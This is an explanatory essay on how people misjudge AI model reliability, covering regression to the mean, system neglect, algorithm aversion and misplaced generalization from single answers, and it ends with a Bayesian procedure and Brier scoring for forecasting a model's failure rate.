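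Training in statistics doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 psychology graduate students that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score combined a true value with random error. They asked for a range that would contain the true value with 95% confidence. Since the population average is 100, the range should center on a number below 140 (136 if the test's reliability is 0.9). But 73 students centered it on 140, and 11 centered it higher.

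### Crediting a new prompt for a lucky output

The best-known example of this error comes from a flight school. Instructors there had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed maneuver, and they complained that praise made the next attempt worse. ScienceBlog's *Ignore statistics at your peril* quotes a later version in which they also noticed that pilots usually improved after harsh criticism of a rough landing. They concluded that criticism works and praise does harm.

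Regression to the mean explains both observations. Whatever the instructor says, a worse landing is likely to follow an exceptionally good one, and a better landing is likely to follow an exceptionally bad one. When Kahneman and Tversky gave their graduate students the part of the story about praise, none of them suggested regression as the cause.

People who edit prompts are in the instructors' position. Suppose a user of the erratic system rewrites the prompt after every failure, and the changes make no difference. The next output will still score 7 in 80% of cases. Over 100 outputs, the user will see about 20 failures and conclude that about 16 of the rewrites worked. Changing the prompt after a good output will seem useless or harmful, because the next output can't score above 7 and has a 20% chance of scoring 0. The user may end up with a long prompt full of stern instructions, each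 added just before a good answer.

To find out whether a change to the prompt helped, the user should rerun the old prompt in a new session, so that the failed answer isn't part of the conversation. Even one rerun is informative. Suppose the user considers two explanations equally likely: the system fails at random one time in five, or it always fails on a fifth of prompts, including this one. If the rerun succeeds, the second explanation is wrong. If it fails, the probability of the second explanation rises from 50% to 83%, and if a new prompt works, the change probably helped. The coding tests by Zhou and colleagues showed that this does happen.

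A fair comparison requires the same number of fresh runs for each prompt. The original failure doesn't count, because it is the reason the user started the comparison. If the old prompt fails 20% of the time, adding that failure to five reruns would raise its expected measured failure rate to 33%. Small improvements take many runs to confirm. If a new prompt cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the user needs about 200 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few people will do that for an everyday task, but they can at least avoid treating one good answer as proof that the new prompt is better.

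### Reacting to a bad answer without considering its source

A bad answer can also make users suspect that the model has changed, for example because its developer has updated it. How strongly they should suspect this depends on how often the model failed before and how often such changes happen.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that an update has raised a model's failure rate to 40%. The table shows how that probability should change after bad answers from two models.

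| Evidence | Model that used to fail 20% of the time | Model that used to fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any bad answer | 2% | 2% |
| After one bad answer | 4% | 45% |
| After three in a row | 14% | 99.9% |

One failure is nearly meaningless if it comes from the first model, but alarming if it comes from the second. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) found that people don't distinguish enough between such cases. People respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it, which Massey and Wu call system neglect.

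In their experiments, a computer started by drawing balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the contents of both bins. In the noisiest version, the first bin was 60% red and the second was 60% blue, so a blue ball was weak evidence of a switch. In the most precise version, both figures were 90%.

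In one experiment, 50 students predicted the color of each ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was 11% if signals were noisy and switches rare, and 90% if signals were precise and switches frequent.

The 90% figure overstates how slow participants were. In that version, a single blue ball typically raises the probability of a switch from about 22% to 78%, so even a perfect forecaster would never start at exactly 50%. But an average as high as 90% suggests that many participants waited for a second blue ball. This jump in probability does not explain the 11% figure.

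In another experiment, which gives cleaner evidence, Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls for which the correct probability of a switch was about the same in every version, close to 50% on average. The 32 participants tended to overestimate this probability when signals were noisy and switches rare, and to underestimate it when signals were precise and switches common. For 29 of them, most comparisons between versions fit this pattern.

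System neglect is a claim about how people's reactions compare across conditions. In the first experiment, people reacted too little in 11 of the 12 versions, but the underreaction was generally larger when signals were precise and switches were frequent. Practice reduced the error somewhat at the start but didn't eliminate it over 18 rounds.

Later research supports the finding. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, report that Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found system neglect in 2011 with signals that varied continuously. Such signals are more like a series of quality scores than colored balls are. A more recent brain-imaging study, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the ball task with 30 people and found the same pattern.

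If AI users behave similarly, they will be too quick to decide that an erratic model has deteriorated and too slow to notice that a dependable one has. The second error may do more harm, because people are less likely to check the work of a model they trust.

### When a correct bold forecast is a bad sign

Instead of making their own forecasts, users can follow those of someone else, such as a commentator who correctly predicted that an obscure model would outperform the rest. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. It supports this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

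Careful forecasters seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare and the evidence is noisy. People who overreact to evidence predict them often and are sometimes right. Suppose two forecasters see the same noisy signal of how well each new product will do. Success follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the signal has the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster predicts half the signal, following the regression formula for a reliability coefficient of 0.5. The bold forecaster predicts the full signal. A "hit" is a product whose success is above 2.

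| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hits predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of predicted hits that happen | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error, all products | 0.5 | 1 |

The bold forecaster identifies ten times as many hits, but his squared error is twice as large, and most of the products he predicts will be hits are not. Someone who judges the forecasters only by the products that became hits will pick the less accurate one.

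In the *Wall Street Journal* data, the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation and came closest in the final period, but had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before. These are individual cases, and the general argument rests more on the model and the experiments.

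Bold forecasts are sometimes justified. If the signal had no noise, the bold forecaster in the example would be right every time. And if missing a hit costs an investor far more than a false alarm, the investor might reasonably prefer the forecaster who catches 64% of the hits.

Success may also make forecasters bolder. *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* found that after financial analysts had beaten the median for four quarters, their earnings forecasts were less accurate and further from the consensus. Regression to the mean could explain a loss of accuracy after a lucky run, but it wouldn't by itself push forecasts away from the consensus, so overconfidence is a plausible cause.

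The remedy is to score all of a person's forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that scoring only the cases where an extreme event occurred is bound to discredit skillful forecasts when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

### Losing confidence after seeing a machine err

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In most of the studies, that person was the participant. Before choosing, participants saw how the model had performed, how the person had performed, both, or neither.

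The model forecast better than people in every study. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when forecasting the success of business students, and nearly twice as large when ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

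The table shows participants' average confidence in the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model. Seeing their own, larger errors made no significant difference to participants' confidence in themselves.

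Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model. It missed a student's true percentile rank by about 23 points on average, and they may have expected better from a "sophisticated" model. Their mistake was to choose a worse forecaster instead. Participants who were equally confident in the model and the person mostly bet on the person. Dietvorst later proposed that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, which could explain part of this preference if they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be almost exactly right.

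These participants bet on a simple statistical formula, so the results may not carry over to chatbots, which can apologize and explain themselves. But the studies suggest that before giving up on a model after a bad answer, it is useful to check how often the alternative fails on the same tasks.

### Generalizing from one answer to other questions

A chatbot can do thousands of tasks, and nobody can test them all, so users have to guess from a few answers where else it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function.

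Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, covering 79 tasks from two standard tests. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs for which people would.

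People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model of the judgments. This can be sensible, because failing an easy question suggests that a system will also fail harder ones, while answering it correctly is little evidence that the system will get harder ones right.

A language model's abilities don't always follow the pattern people expect. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then failed a basic arithmetic question. Seeing the economics answer had made people more confident that it would get the arithmetic right.

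As a result, a more capable model can have a lower success rate in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and its owner uses it only for that. Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not elementary calculus. Its owner sees it solve an advanced calculus problem, assumes it can do elementary calculus too, and uses it equally often for all three. Model A succeeds every time, while model B succeeds only two-thirds of the time.

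To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the models' answers. A model scores b on a question it gets right and α(1 − b) on one it gets wrong, where b is the believed chance that it would succeed. A larger α puts more weight on misplaced confidence and represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The table gives the average scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, for users with different thresholds.

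| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

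The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 both mean that people would have given the model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca differ by only a percentage point or two. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and a program predicted people's beliefs about each model. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than a weak model's. The study also recorded each answer only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show how people generalize from a model that answers the same question differently each time.

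### What happens when the quality of advice changes

Even an accurate forecast becomes outdated if the system changes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants to see how well people perform when an AI's advice becomes unreliable.

In the clearest test, participants completed 30 trials in which they chose a chess move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th trial.

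| Trials | Good suggestions | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Participants' first choices, made before they saw the advice, didn't decline similarly, so the bad advice was responsible for the drop. In the first five trials after the change, participants did about as well as if they had followed every suggestion, but they then partly recovered.

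A user who learned after each move whether the advice had been good could have noticed the change quickly, because bad advice was four times as likely after the change as before it. If the user had put the chance of a change at 2%, three bad suggestions in a row would have raised it to 57%. The slow response fits the tendency to underreact to fairly precise signals, though the experiment didn't test system neglect.

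Only 8.3% of the participants included in that analysis regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. This is less bad than it sounds, because they had good advice earlier. Someone who immediately started ignoring the AI would have fallen back to their unaided level, which might have been well below 90% of their earlier performance.

Distrusting all advice isn't a solution either. In a study of art judgments, misleading AI advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%, but participants who were misled less also tended to do worse when the AI was right. Teaching people to judge their own performance may not help much. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made people's self-estimates more accurate, but they did no better when the AI's advice was wrong.

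### A procedure for forecasting a model's failures

The following procedure gives the user a number they can check instead of an overall impression. Suppose a company is considering a new model to write replies to refund requests.

1. **Define a failure and the task.** For example, a failure is a reply that states the refund policy incorrectly. Make separate forecasts for other tasks, even if they seem easier.

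2. **Start from a base rate.** Find out how often similar models fail at this task. Suppose the average is 10%, and the rates differ between models with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. A Beta(2, 18) distribution fits these figures, and it counts as much as 20 earlier outputs with two failures.

3. **Add the new evidence, weighted by its noise.** After n outputs with r failures, the estimate is (2 + r)/(20 + n). Five good outputs lower it only from 10% to 8%, and two failures in five raise it to 16%. Intuition might suggest 0% and 40%. After 100 outputs with 20 failures, the estimate is 18%, because a large sample deserves more weight than the base rate.

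4. **Convert the estimate into a forecast for the actual job.** After five good outputs, the chance that the next ten replies contain no failure is 49%. That may be too low for a company that plans to send them unchecked.

5. **Forecast the alternative too.** Estimate how often the current staff or the old system makes the same mistake, using the same definition and similar requests.

6. **Decide in advance what would count as a change.** Keep 50 test prompts and rerun them regularly. If a thorough test has put the failure rate at 8%, ten or more failures in 50 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the rate had risen to 30%, there would be a 96% chance of seeing at least that many. One bad reply is not a reason to switch models.

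7. **Write down the probability before seeing the next outputs, and score it afterwards.** A common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability of failure and x is 1 if the output fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

If the true failure rate is f and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second term grows as the forecast moves away from the true rate. For the erratic system, which fails 20% of the time, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of 5% scores 0.18 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

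It takes many outputs to tell a good forecaster from an overconfident one. After ten outputs from the erratic system, there is about a 38% chance that a forecaster who always put the risk of failure at 5% will have a better score than one who correctly put it at 20%. After 100 outputs, that chance falls to about 3%.
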